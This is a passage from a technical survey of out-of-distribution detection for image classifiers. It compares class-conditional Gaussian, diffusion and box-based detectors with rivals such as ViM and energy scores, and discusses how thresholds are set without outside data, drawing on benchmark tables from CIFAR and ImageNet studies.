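Either change alone adds 0.003, but together they add 0.030, so the class autoencoders account for most of the gain only when they work location by location. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet with 10 known classes, length-corrected reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.913, below the 0.935 of an ordinary classifier's confidence. Including feature length as a sign of familiarity raised it to 0.948. As with the flows, the study has no single autoencoder for all the classes, so it compares class models with a linear layer but not with a class-free model.

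In *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) model each class as a mixture of Gaussians. They expand the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 to 8,192 attributes and divide these into 32 groups of 256. Each class has a mean, a covariance and a weight for each group. They train the encoder jointly with the group means and weights, and also train it to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same image. In their main test, they split ImageNet into ten sets of 100 classes, trained on one set and used the other nine as out-of-distribution data.

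Li, Zhou and colleagues use a weighted sum of the Mahalanobis distances in the 32 groups as their final score, because computing the full density caused numerical overflow. That sum equals the squared distance under a single Gaussian per class that ignores correlations between groups, so at test time the detector is closer to the 2018 method than one would expect of a mixture model. The grouping does make a separate covariance for each class practical. The covariance matrix for a group of 256 attributes has 32,896 distinct entries, compared with about 34 million for all 8,192 attributes together. Li, Zhou and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods, but a comparison with detectors on ordinary features cannot separate the effect of the new encoder from that of the new class models.

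### How much depends on the encoder

For most of these detectors, changing the encoder made a larger difference than changing the class model. In Müller and Hein's results, pretraining ConvNeXtV2-B on ImageNet-21k lowered the miss rate of the original distance by 21 percentage points, while normalising the features without this pretraining lowered it by 9. Across the 44 encoders, the normalised distance missed between 17.7% and 52.5% of out-of-distribution inputs. Ordinary confidence with the best encoder missed 27.0%, which was lower than the normalised distance's average miss rate.

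Ren and colleagues' results also support this. Training the vision transformer on CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC of the plain distance by 27 points, twice as much as subtracting the background did before that training. Huang and colleagues' baseline is another example. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 0.797 for ordinary confidence with 100 ImageNet classes known and 900 unknown. Huang and colleagues' own classifier reached 0.910 with a smaller network, and the class autoencoders raised that to 0.937.

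Using separate class means clearly helps on near-OOD inputs, where it improved results by as much as 22 points with the encoder held fixed. There is weaker evidence for modeling each class with anything more complex than a mean, because the studies of flows, autoencoders and mixtures also changed other things.

Results with large pre-trained encoders should be interpreted cautiously, because the encoders' training data may include the classes treated as out-of-distribution. An encoder that has already learned to recognise a plant species will probably separate it from the known classes more easily than one that has never seen it. A low miss rate on such plants may therefore be weak evidence of how well the method detects objects that are new to both the encoder and the detector.

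## Experiments on setting thresholds without outside examples

In-distribution data are enough to set a detector's threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. But a detector has other settings, such as which layers of the network to use and how much weight to give each. Many researchers chose these using out-of-distribution examples, often from the same dataset on which they then tested the detector. The miss rates they reported may therefore be lower than those of a system whose designers don't know what kind of out-of-distribution inputs to expect.

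### Settings chosen on the test outsiders

ODIN has two settings of this kind. It divides the classifier's raw outputs by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities, and it changes each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises confidence. According to Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) in *Generalized ODIN*, ODIN's developers tried 21 values of ε on an equal mixture of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images and kept the one with the lowest miss rate at 95% acceptance. They chose ε separately for each outside dataset.

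Lee and colleagues chose the pixel change and layer weights of their Mahalanobis detector the same way. According to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), most methods at the time were tuned on examples from the outside dataset used to test them.

Lee and colleagues also tried choosing the settings on adversarial examples made from in-distribution images. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and LSUN as the out-of-distribution data, the detector did worse with these settings than with settings chosen on LSUN images. Adversarial examples remove the need for outside data, but using them still means guessing what out-of-distribution inputs are like.

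In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) also used outside data, although their method's main selling point was that it didn't need any. They trained a classifier on in-distribution data only, with a second output that estimates the classifier's confidence. But when they added ODIN's pixel change to compare the two methods, they chose its size, ε, using 1,000 held-out images from each outside dataset.

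### Tuning ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on in-distribution data

Hsu and colleagues replaced each of these choices with one that needs no outsiders. They fixed T at 1,000 and gave all layers equal weight. For the pixel change, they tried six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 and kept the one that made held-out in-distribution images look most familiar:

ε* = argmin over ε of Σᵢ o(x̂ᵢ)

Here x̂ᵢ is the i-th held-out image after a pixel change of size ε. The rule relies on the original ODIN work's observation that this change makes images look more familiar, with a larger effect on in-distribution images than on out-of-distribution ones. In-distribution data can't show whether this holds for a new kind of out-of-distribution image.

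The table gives each method's FPR95 with a DenseNet when the method is tuned either on the out-of-distribution test inputs or on in-distribution (ID) data alone. The last column shows results for a classifier that Hsu and colleagues proposed.

| Known data, outsiders | ODIN, tuned on outsiders | ODIN, ID only | Mahalanobis, tuned on outsiders | Mahalanobis, ID only | New classifier, ID only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
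| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 57.4% | 40.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 58.8% | 36.0% | 8.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 29.4% | 64.7% | 17.5% | 56.7% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 7.6% | 48.1% | 5.0% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 3.8% | 40.8% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 13.8% | 51.3% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 6.0% |
| Average | 28.5% | 46.9% | 9.4% | 19.8% | 8.1% |

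Without outside data, the Mahalanobis detector did worse on all six pairs, and its average miss rate doubled. Most of the increase came from CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the miss rate more than tripled. The drop in AUROC on that pair, from 0.972 to 0.899, looks much less serious.

ODIN also got worse on average, but it improved on two pairs. Tuning a detector on the outside examples used to test it should not make it worse at finding them, so something else must have differed. Hsu and colleagues copied the original methods' figures from Lee and colleagues' paper, so the networks probably came from separate training runs. The differences in the table are therefore only rough estimates of the effect of tuning.

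The new classifier computes the raw output for class k as a ratio, hₖ(x) / g(x). The numerator measures how well the features match a learned vector for class k, and the denominator is one number per input, shared by all classes. Training uses the ordinary classification loss. g is meant to absorb the general level of confidence, leaving hₖ to measure absolute fit. The detector uses the largest hₖ as its familiarity score. One version defines hₖ as the negative squared distance to a learned class centre, which makes it close to a Gaussian class model with equal variance in every direction. The version in the table instead uses the angle between the features and the class vector.

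This classifier missed fewer out-of-distribution inputs on average than the Mahalanobis detector tuned on outside examples, so a better score can make up for not having those examples. But using it requires training a new classifier, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.9%, compared with 77.0% for an ordinary one.

These results come from small images, and most of the outsiders differ from the known data in style. Hsu and colleagues ran a harder test with DomainNet, a collection of larger images in 345 classes. They trained on photographs of about half the classes and used photographs of the other half as outsiders. The Mahalanobis detector tuned on in-distribution data had an AUROC of only 0.536 and missed 94.9% of the outsiders. The new classifier had an AUROC of 0.698, and ordinary confidence did better than both, at 0.751.

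Yet the same Mahalanobis detector separated random noise from photographs almost perfectly. Weighting all layers equally may be part of the reason, since early layers respond mostly to colour and texture, which distinguish noise from photographs but not one kind of object from another. Hsu and colleagues did not test a version tuned on out-of-distribution examples here, so it is unclear how much tuning would have helped.

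### A threshold from one outside dataset, tested on another

Someone who does have outside examples might use them to set the threshold and hope that it works for other outsiders. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested this with three datasets at a time:

1. Train the underlying model on the known data.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate the known data from one outside dataset.
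3. Measure accuracy on an equal mixture of known data and a different outside dataset.

The experiments used seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, which gave 308 combinations for each method. For comparison, they also included the usual test, which uses the same outside dataset in steps 2 and 3, on all 46 possible pairs.

An ordinary classifier trained to separate known images from outsiders was almost perfect in the usual test, but its accuracy fell to 68% on a different outside dataset, where guessing would give 50%. With equal numbers of known images and outsiders, accuracy is one minus the average of the false alarm and miss rates, so the two rates added up to 64%. ODIN did best on larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%, so its two error rates averaged a total of more than 40%.

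The methods with the most parameters fitted to the first outside dataset tended to lose the most accuracy on the second. The classifier had millions of adjustable weights, while ODIN had only its threshold, T and ε. This is a reason to fit few settings, even when some outside data are available.

Two of the methods used generative models, but each was a single model of all the known classes. Detection using an autoencoder's reconstruction error was nearly perfect with MNIST as the known data but much worse on photographs. Detection using the likelihood from PixelCNN++ did worse than guessing in some settings. Shafaei and colleagues improved the autoencoder's accuracy by rejecting images with unusually low errors as well as unusually high ones, which is the same idea as a two-sided typicality test.

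The study by Shafaei and colleagues shows the risk of relying on out-of-distribution examples, but not how well thresholds set on in-distribution data work. They describe how to run their test on detectors that use no such examples, but every method they evaluated used some.

### Misclassified images as stand-in outsiders

DeVries and Taylor used misclassified held-out images from the in-distribution data as stand-ins for out-of-distribution inputs, because a classifier is often less confident about both. They chose the threshold that best separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones, then used it to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

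The experiment used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and a mixture of Tiny ImageNet and two scene datasets, LSUN and iSUN, as the out-of-distribution data. The table gives the detection error, the average of the false alarm and miss rates.

| Network | Ordinary confidence, threshold from outsiders | Ordinary confidence, threshold from mistakes | Learned confidence, threshold from outsiders | Learned confidence, threshold from mistakes |
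|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Setting the threshold on misclassified examples instead of real out-of-distribution examples raised the error by at most 0.6 percentage points for ordinary confidence and by 0.9 to 1.8 points for learned confidence. With the DenseNet, learned confidence went from having the lower error of the two to having the higher one.

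In every case, the threshold set on misclassified in-distribution examples was stricter than the best threshold for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. It should therefore have caused more false alarms and fewer misses, but DeVries and Taylor report only detection error, the average of the two rates. A system that mostly receives in-distribution inputs could produce many more false alarms even though detection error rose only slightly.

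The approach also needs a classifier that makes enough mistakes. These networks misclassified about 3% to 5% of CIFAR-10, so 10,000 held-out images would supply 300 to 500 stand-ins. A digit classifier with an error rate of 0.5% would supply only 50.

The rule may also suit confidence scores better than class models. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is likely to be misclassified, but it may fit both class models fairly well. If many misclassified digits are like this, their OOD scores overlap with those of ordinary digits and provide little information for setting a threshold. DeVries and Taylor did not test the rule on generative models.

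### One threshold or one for each class

Guarrera and colleagues measured the effect of using a separate threshold for each predicted class. They applied detectors with and without separate thresholds to seven trained networks, aiming to accept 95% of in-distribution images. They tested most of the networks on 19 outside datasets after removing images of known classes.

The table shows five of the networks. The acceptance rates are the lowest and highest for any class, with the classifier's largest raw output as the score. Each miss rate is an average over the outside datasets, first with one threshold for all classes and then with one per class.

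| Known data | Acceptance, one threshold | Acceptance, one per class | Misses, largest raw output | Misses, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2–97.5% | 94.9–95.0% | 39%, then 42% | 45%, then 47% |
| SVHN | 91.0–96.7% | 94.9–95.0% | 8%, then 8% | 6%, then 4% |
| German traffic signs | 75.9–100% | 93.3–95.0% | 33%, then 35% | 75%, then 71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% | 73%, then 71% | 70%, then 67% |
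| ImageNet | 72.9–100% | 90.0–94.9% | 57%, then 65% | Not tested |

A single threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images overall gave very different false alarm rates across classes. On ImageNet, the detector rejected 27% of the images assigned to one class and none of those assigned to another. If the mix of classes changed, the overall false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 27%. On CIFAR-10, the possible range was only 2.5% to 8.8%.

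Using a separate threshold for each class usually raised or lowered the miss rate by a few percentage points. The largest increase in the table was 8 points, on ImageNet. The miss rate could rise if out-of-distribution inputs tend to be assigned to classes whose thresholds became looser, though the study doesn't test this.

The acceptance rates in the third column are nearly identical across classes, with a reported standard deviation of 0.03, and no class exceeds 95.0%. CIFAR-10 has about 1,000 test images per class, so even with perfectly chosen thresholds, chance would make the rates vary between classes by about 0.7 percentage points. Guarrera and colleagues therefore seem to have set the thresholds on the same images they used to measure acceptance. If so, the rates are equal by construction and would vary more on new images.

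Guarrera and colleagues also tested the effect of a badly placed threshold. They moved the single threshold 50 times by random amounts, up to half the distance to the lowest or highest class threshold, and measured the misses on CIFAR-100. The shifted thresholds often missed more outsiders than the class-wise ones. But they did not shift the class-wise thresholds, so the test can't show which design is less sensitive to misplacement. A shift that raises the miss rate also lowers the false alarm rate, which the test left out. They acknowledge that it is hard to set a meaningful threshold for a class with very few examples.

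### Rotated and flipped copies

DUO, the diffusion detector from Javid and colleagues, uses altered copies of in-distribution images to choose its settings. There are three choices to make: the layer at which to measure feature sensitivity, the amounts of noise to add, and how to weight sensitivity against reconstruction error. Javid and colleagues make all three with 500 held-out in-distribution images:

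1. Rotate each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and flip it vertically. For each candidate layer, compute the AUROC for telling the copies from the originals by their sensitivity, and keep the layer with the highest average.
2. At that layer, measure the sensitivity of the original images at five noise levels. Keep the three levels where it varies least relative to its mean, and give the steadier ones more weight.
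3. Choose the weight γ of the reconstruction error that best separates the copies from the originals.

For the third step, let Δ_R and Δ_S be the amounts by which the copies raise the average reconstruction error and sensitivity, measured in standard deviations of the original images. Let ρ be the correlation between the two measures on the originals. The combined score separates the two groups by

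d(γ) = [γΔ_R + (1 − γ)Δ_S] / √[γ² + (1 − γ)² + 2γ(1 − γ)ρ]

When the best weight lies between 0 and 1, it is

γ = (Δ_R − ρΔ_S) / [(1 − ρ)(Δ_R + Δ_S)]

For CIFAR-10, the copies gave Δ_R = 0.44, Δ_S = 2.63 and ρ = −0.10, so γ was about 0.21 and sensitivity counted for most of the score.

This procedure gave an average AUROC of 0.897 over 12 pairs of datasets. Always weighting the two measures equally gave 0.887, so the choice of weight mattered little on average. Javid and colleagues also tried choosing the layer and noise levels using one outside dataset, which raised the average to 0.920. They conclude that the method for choosing them could be improved.

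However, their individual results suggest that the outside examples helped only with outsiders of the same kind, which fits what Shafaei and colleagues found. In four of the 12 pairs, the test outsiders were different images from the same dataset as the outside examples used for tuning. On those four pairs, the average AUROC was 0.853 with in-distribution tuning and 0.928 with outside tuning. On the other eight, the averages were 0.918 and 0.917, respectively.

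Whether rotated and flipped copies are fair substitutes for out-of-distribution inputs depends on the in-distribution data and on those inputs. A rotated photograph keeps its colours and textures, so the copies mainly test whether a measure responds to the arrangement of an image. House numbers differ from the CIFAR-10 photographs in other ways. The copies of CIFAR-10 images had slightly higher reconstruction errors than the originals, which suggests that out-of-distribution inputs should too. But house numbers had lower errors than the originals, so reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.148 for detecting them. DUO still detected them well only because sensitivity had most of the weight.

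No fixed weighting of sensitivity and reconstruction error would have been best for every outside dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, sensitivity alone detected house numbers better than the chosen mixture did (AUROC 0.899 versus 0.839), and reconstruction error alone detected celebrity faces better than the mixture did (0.697 versus 0.544).

For some data, the copies look like ordinary inputs. A tissue slide or satellite image has no natural upright position, so a rotated one is as ordinary as the original. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and a 0 still looks like a 0. With such data, the first step would favor layers that respond to changes a detector should ignore. Javid and colleagues use the copies only to compare settings, which is less demanding than using them to set a threshold. If a threshold were chosen to reject upside-down cats, it would be unclear how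 often it would reject trucks.

### Thresholds fixed before the test

Applications with few training examples usually have few calibration examples too. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, studied the effect of training set size. They trained digit classifiers on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST images, with equal numbers per class, and used clothing pictures as one of the out-of-distribution sets.

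One of their scores compares the network's raw outputs for an input with those for nearby training examples in each class. The score is the distance to the closest class plus an overall distance, minus the average distance to the other classes. They computed it with an ordinary network and with a Bayesian one, which averages outputs over many plausible sets of weights. The table gives AUROCs on the clothing pictures.

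| Training images | Ordinary network, uncertainty of its probabilities | Ordinary network, class distances | Bayesian network, class distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.524 | 0.792 | 0.901 |
| 1,000 | 0.680 | 0.803 | 0.933 |
| 5,000 | 0.793 | 0.953 | 0.979 |

Class distances detected out-of-distribution inputs much better than the uncertainty of the probabilities did when training data were scarce. Hsu and colleagues similarly found that the Mahalanobis detector needed the least training data of the six detectors they compared. Neither study varied the size of the calibration set or made it uneven across classes.

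The studies also differ in where the threshold comes from and in which errors they report.

| Study | Source of the threshold | Measures reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Accepts 95% of in-distribution images | AUROC and miss rate |
| Shafaei and colleagues | An outside dataset not used in the test | Accuracy |
| DeVries and Taylor, threshold from mistakes | Misclassified in-distribution images | Average of the two error rates |
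| Guarrera and colleagues | Accepts 95% of in-distribution images, overall or per class | False alarms per class and miss rate |
| Javid and colleagues | None | AUROC |
| Raina and Schmah | Catches 95% of outsiders | AUROC and false alarm rate |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Accepts 95% of unseen in-distribution examples | AUROC and miss rate |

Only Guarrera and colleagues report false alarms at a threshold set from in-distribution data, and they apparently measured them on the same images they used to set the threshold. Their simulations of drift reweighted those images to change the mix of classes, so the simulations did not cover changes within a class, such as those caused by a new camera. Shafaei and colleagues fixed the threshold before the final test, as did DeVries and Taylor, but both groups combined false alarms and misses into one number. An average error of 10% could mean 10% of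 each, or 1% false alarms and 19% misses.

The theory predicts roughly what such a test would find with a calibration set the size of DUO's. With 500 images, the false alarm rate of a 5% conformal threshold would have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across calibration sets. With ten classes of 50 images each and separate thresholds, the false alarm rate for each class would average 3.9%, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. With 100 classes of five images each, the detector could not reject any input at the 5% level, because that requires at least 19 calibration images per class.

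## Comparisons with other detection methods on shared benchmarks

Most of the experiments so far compared class models with a classifier's confidence or with ODIN. Several other detectors use the same trained classifier without modelling each class, and some need less computation. Shared benchmarks test every method on the same in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, usually with the same encoder, so they show more directly what the class models add.

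### The rival methods

The simplest rival is the highest softmax probability, which earlier sections call ordinary confidence. If aₖ(x) is the classifier's raw output for class k, the score is

o(x) = −maxₖ p(k | x), where p(k | x) = exp aₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp aⱼ(x)

Energy uses the raw outputs before they become probabilities:

o(x) = −log Σₖ exp aₖ(x)

A two-class classifier with raw outputs of 10 and 2 for one input and 4 and −4 for another gives both a confidence of 0.9997, because confidence depends only on the difference between the outputs. Their energies are about −10 and −4, so the second input looks less familiar. If each output equaled log [p(k) p(x | k)], the energy would be −log p(x), the score of a mixture of class models. Ordinary training does not ensure this, since adding the same number to all of an input's outputs leaves the training loss unchanged. A similar score uses only the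 largest output.

Nearest-neighbour detection compares the test input with stored training examples:

o(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f̂(x₍ₘ₎)‖

Here f̂(x) is the feature vector divided by its length, and x₍ₘ₎ is the m-th closest training example. The method assumes no particular shape for the known data, but it must store every training example's features. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images with 2,048 features each, that is about 2.5 billion numbers, compared with about 4 million for the class means and shared covariance of a Mahalanobis detector.

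ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the energy with a distance. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and takes the part of the test input's features that lies outside them, r(x). The score is

o(x) = α‖r(x)‖ − log Σₖ exp aₖ(x)

The constant α scales the first term to match the average largest raw output on the training data. In effect, α‖r(x)‖ is the raw output of an extra class for out-of-distribution inputs.

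Outlier exposure trains the classifier on sample outsiders as well as known data. It minimizes

E_id[−log p(y | x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x)]

The second term is smallest when the classifier gives all K classes the same probability, so training lowers the classifier's confidence on the samples. The detector then uses ordinary confidence.

Finally, a single diffusion model can learn all the known data without labels. The detector adds noise to an input at several levels t, removes it with the model's denoiser D_t, and averages the reconstruction errors:

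o(x) = (1/T) Σ_t ‖x − D_t(x_t)‖²

Jaziri and colleagues extend this in their detector, DISC, which also compares the structure and texture of the noisy and denoised images. An isolation forest fitted to in-distribution data combines these measurements into one score.

The table compares what the methods require. The last column excludes the encoder or classifier pass, which every method except the pixel diffusion model needs.

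| Method | Class labels | Outside data | Training beyond the classifier | Further work per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Yes | No | Only means and a covariance | One distance per class |
| Class-conditional diffusion on features | Yes | No | A small diffusion model | Many passes through a small network |
| Highest softmax probability | For the classifier | No | None | Almost none |
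| Energy | For the classifier | No | None | Almost none |
| Nearest neighbours | Not for the detector | No | None, but it stores all training features | A search through the stored features |
| ViM | For the classifier | No | Only the main directions and α | One projection |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | Yes | Retraining with sample outsiders | Almost none |
| One diffusion model on pixels | No | No | A large diffusion model | Many passes through a large network |

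"No" in the third column means that a method can run without outside data. Its settings may still be chosen using outside examples, as with the number m in nearest-neighbour detection.

### A class-conditional diffusion model against eleven rivals

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* reports the closest direct comparison. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of ImageNet images and compared using its likelihoods as a detector with eleven published detectors on the same encoders.

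A trained diffusion model defines a smooth path that carries each feature vector h₀ to a point h₁ that resembles Gaussian noise. If v(h, t) is the velocity along this path, then

log p₀(h₀) = log p₁(h₁) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(h_t, t) dt

The first term is easy to compute because p₁ is a known Gaussian. The integral corrects for how much the path stretches or compresses volume. Working with features makes this fast. Training took about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the model scored about 1,500 feature vectors per second.

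The class-conditional version uses only the class that the ordinary classifier predicts, not the closest of all the class models, so it can't correct the classifier's label. The diffusion model also learns from predicted labels instead of true ones. If the classifier tends to label certain wolves as huskies, those wolves help define the husky model, which should reduce false alarms on similar wolves later.

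The out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs came from four datasets: OpenImage-O (varied photographs), Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. Only ImageNet-O counts as near-OOD. The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets for six classifiers, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

| Method | ViT | Swin | DeiT | RepVGG | ResNet-50d | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.894 | 0.876 | 0.795 | 0.781 | 0.780 | 0.773 |
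| Energy | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.764 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.925 | 0.922 | 0.855 | 0.878 | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.960 | 0.922 | 0.850 | 0.861 | 0.883 | 0.866 |
| ViM | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.853 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.909 |
| Diffusion on features, no labels | 0.952 | 0.916 | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.832 | 0.817 |
| Diffusion on features, class-conditional | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.834 | 0.841 | 0.828 |

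With the ViT encoder, the class-conditional model narrowly had the best average results. Its AUROC was 0.9635 and its FPR95 was 17.1%, compared with 0.9623 and 18.1% for ViM and 0.9602 and 19.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Most of the advantage came from ImageNet-O, where it missed 32.8% of out-of-distribution inputs and the other two missed about 37%. On OpenImage-O, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, so a lead of 0.0012 in AUROC is weak evidence that the method is better.

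With each of the other five encoders, the class-conditional model did worse than ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. On BiT, its AUROC was 0.828 and ViM's was 0.909. The average AUROC over all six encoders was 0.906 for ViM, 0.890 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.888 for nearest neighbours and 0.871 for the class-conditional diffusion model. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses a single Gaussian per class, was therefore more reliable than the much more flexible diffusion model.

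The last two rows of the table compare the same kind of diffusion model with and without classes. Conditioning on the predicted class raised the AUROC with every encoder, by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. It lowered the miss rate by 5.8 points with ViT but by no more than 1.5 points with the others. The benefit is small, perhaps because the encoders had already learned to separate the classes.

Ding and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model performed poorly with RepVGG, ResNet-50d and BiT because these networks produce more than 2,000 features. The way an encoder was trained matters too. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT and the same 768 features, but the class-conditional model's AUROC was 0.964 with ViT and only 0.838 with DeiT. Every other method in the table also did worse with DeiT than with ViT.

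Ding and colleagues tested nearest neighbours, the residual part of ViM and the unlabelled diffusion model with encoders trained without labels. All three methods had AUROCs between 0.638 and 0.666 with MAE, and between 0.922 and 0.932 with DINOv2, which learned from a much larger collection of images. Switching encoders changed the AUROC by more than 0.25, while switching methods changed it by less than 0.03.

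Among diffusion models of different sizes and quality trained on DINOv2 features, those that gave in-distribution features higher likelihoods were better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. This differs from the results on pixels, where a better density model could be a worse detector, but the feature results cover only one encoder.

### Rankings on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD benchmark covers about 40 methods and four sets of known classes. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other classes. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

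The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD inputs first, then for far-OOD inputs. ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 ImageNet classes. ASH removes some of the network's activations before computing the energy. The classifier is a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a small ResNet on the other datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
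| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.826 / 0.881 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 / 0.935 | 0.750 / 0.817 | 0.787 / 0.913 | 0.721 / 0.927 |
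| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | 0.848 / 0.890 | Not tested |

The original Mahalanobis distance did badly on every benchmark except CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it ranked 17th of the 19 methods that leave the classifier unchanged, for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

The relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, was much better. On near-OOD inputs, it ranked second on CIFAR-10 and fourth on both ImageNet-200 and ImageNet, and it was within a point of the best on CIFAR-100. On far-OOD inputs, it ranked first on CIFAR-100 and third on CIFAR-10, but only 14th on both ImageNet benchmarks. The subtraction removes evidence in directions where the class means agree, and far-OOD inputs often differ in those directions.

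No method was best on every benchmark. Among detectors that leave the classifier unchanged, ASH was the best on ImageNet and one of the worst on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure led by a wide margin on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, but on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200 it did slightly worse than the ordinary confidence score of a classifier trained without outliers. Its training outliers were ImageNet photographs from classes that the tests did not use. They looked more like the near-OOD photographs than like the digits and textures in the far-OOD sets, which probably explains why they helped less with far-OOD inputs.

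OpenOOD provides limited evidence about using one generative model per class, for two reasons. First, the only such models it tests are Gaussians on features, so it leaves out flows, autoencoders and diffusion models trained for each class. Second, it can tune a method's settings on a validation set of out-of-distribution images. These images come from different classes than the out-of-distribution test images, which is fairer than tuning on the test data. But methods with settings to tune can still benefit from them, while the standard Mahalanobis distance on last-layer features cannot, because it has no such settings.

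### Different encoders, different winners

The Mahalanobis distance did poorly on ImageNet partly because the feature vectors were not normalised. *MahaVar* reports results on the same five outside sets, also with a ResNet-50. Without normalisation, the AUROC averaged 0.549 on near-OOD inputs and 0.743 on far-OOD inputs, almost the same as in OpenOOD. Dividing each feature vector by its length raised these averages to 0.747 and 0.953. The far-OOD average would put the distance just behind ASH in the OpenOOD ranking.

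Which detector works also depends on how the encoder was trained, so the architecture alone is not enough to predict it. Müller and Hein compared vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. Feature lengths varied about as much as a Gaussian predicts in one model where the original distance worked well, and far more in others where it worked poorly.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a ResNet-50 and two transformers in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Their own method also describes each class separately. It divides a class's training examples into clusters and forms a box for each cluster from the lowest and highest values of every feature. The score oₖ(x) is the number of features of x that fall outside their ranges in the best-fitting box for class k. A box doesn't define a density,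 but it serves a similar purpose to a class model.

One version scores an input only under the predicted class. Another averages over all the classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities:

o(x) = Σₖ p(k | x) oₖ(x)

The table gives AUROCs with ImageNet as the known data and uses the averaged version of the boxes.

| Method | Near: ResNet-50 | Near: ViT | Near: Swin | Far: ResNet-50 | Far: ViT | Far: Swin |
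|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.735 | 0.768 | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.532 | 0.465 | 0.957 | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.716 | 0.902 | 0.908 | 0.894 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.932 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.790 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.783 | 0.864 | 0.926 | 0.923 |
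| Class boxes | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.951 | 0.920 | 0.930 |

ASH was one of the best methods with ResNet-50 but performed worse than chance with Swin, while the Mahalanobis distance improved greatly with both transformers, ViT and Swin. On near-OOD inputs, the class boxes performed best with both transformers, and the relative Mahalanobis distance came second with ViT. On far-OOD inputs, ViM performed slightly better than the class-based methods with both.

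Averaging over classes improved the boxes' results on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, it raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.755 to 0.786 and the far-OOD AUROC from 0.918 to 0.951. With 1,000 classes, a classifier's top prediction is often uncertain, so a score that relies on one class is fragile. The average also depends on the classifier's confidence, because boxes that fit badly count for more when the probabilities are spread over several classes. Some of the gain may therefore come from combining the classifier's confidence with the fit of the boxes.

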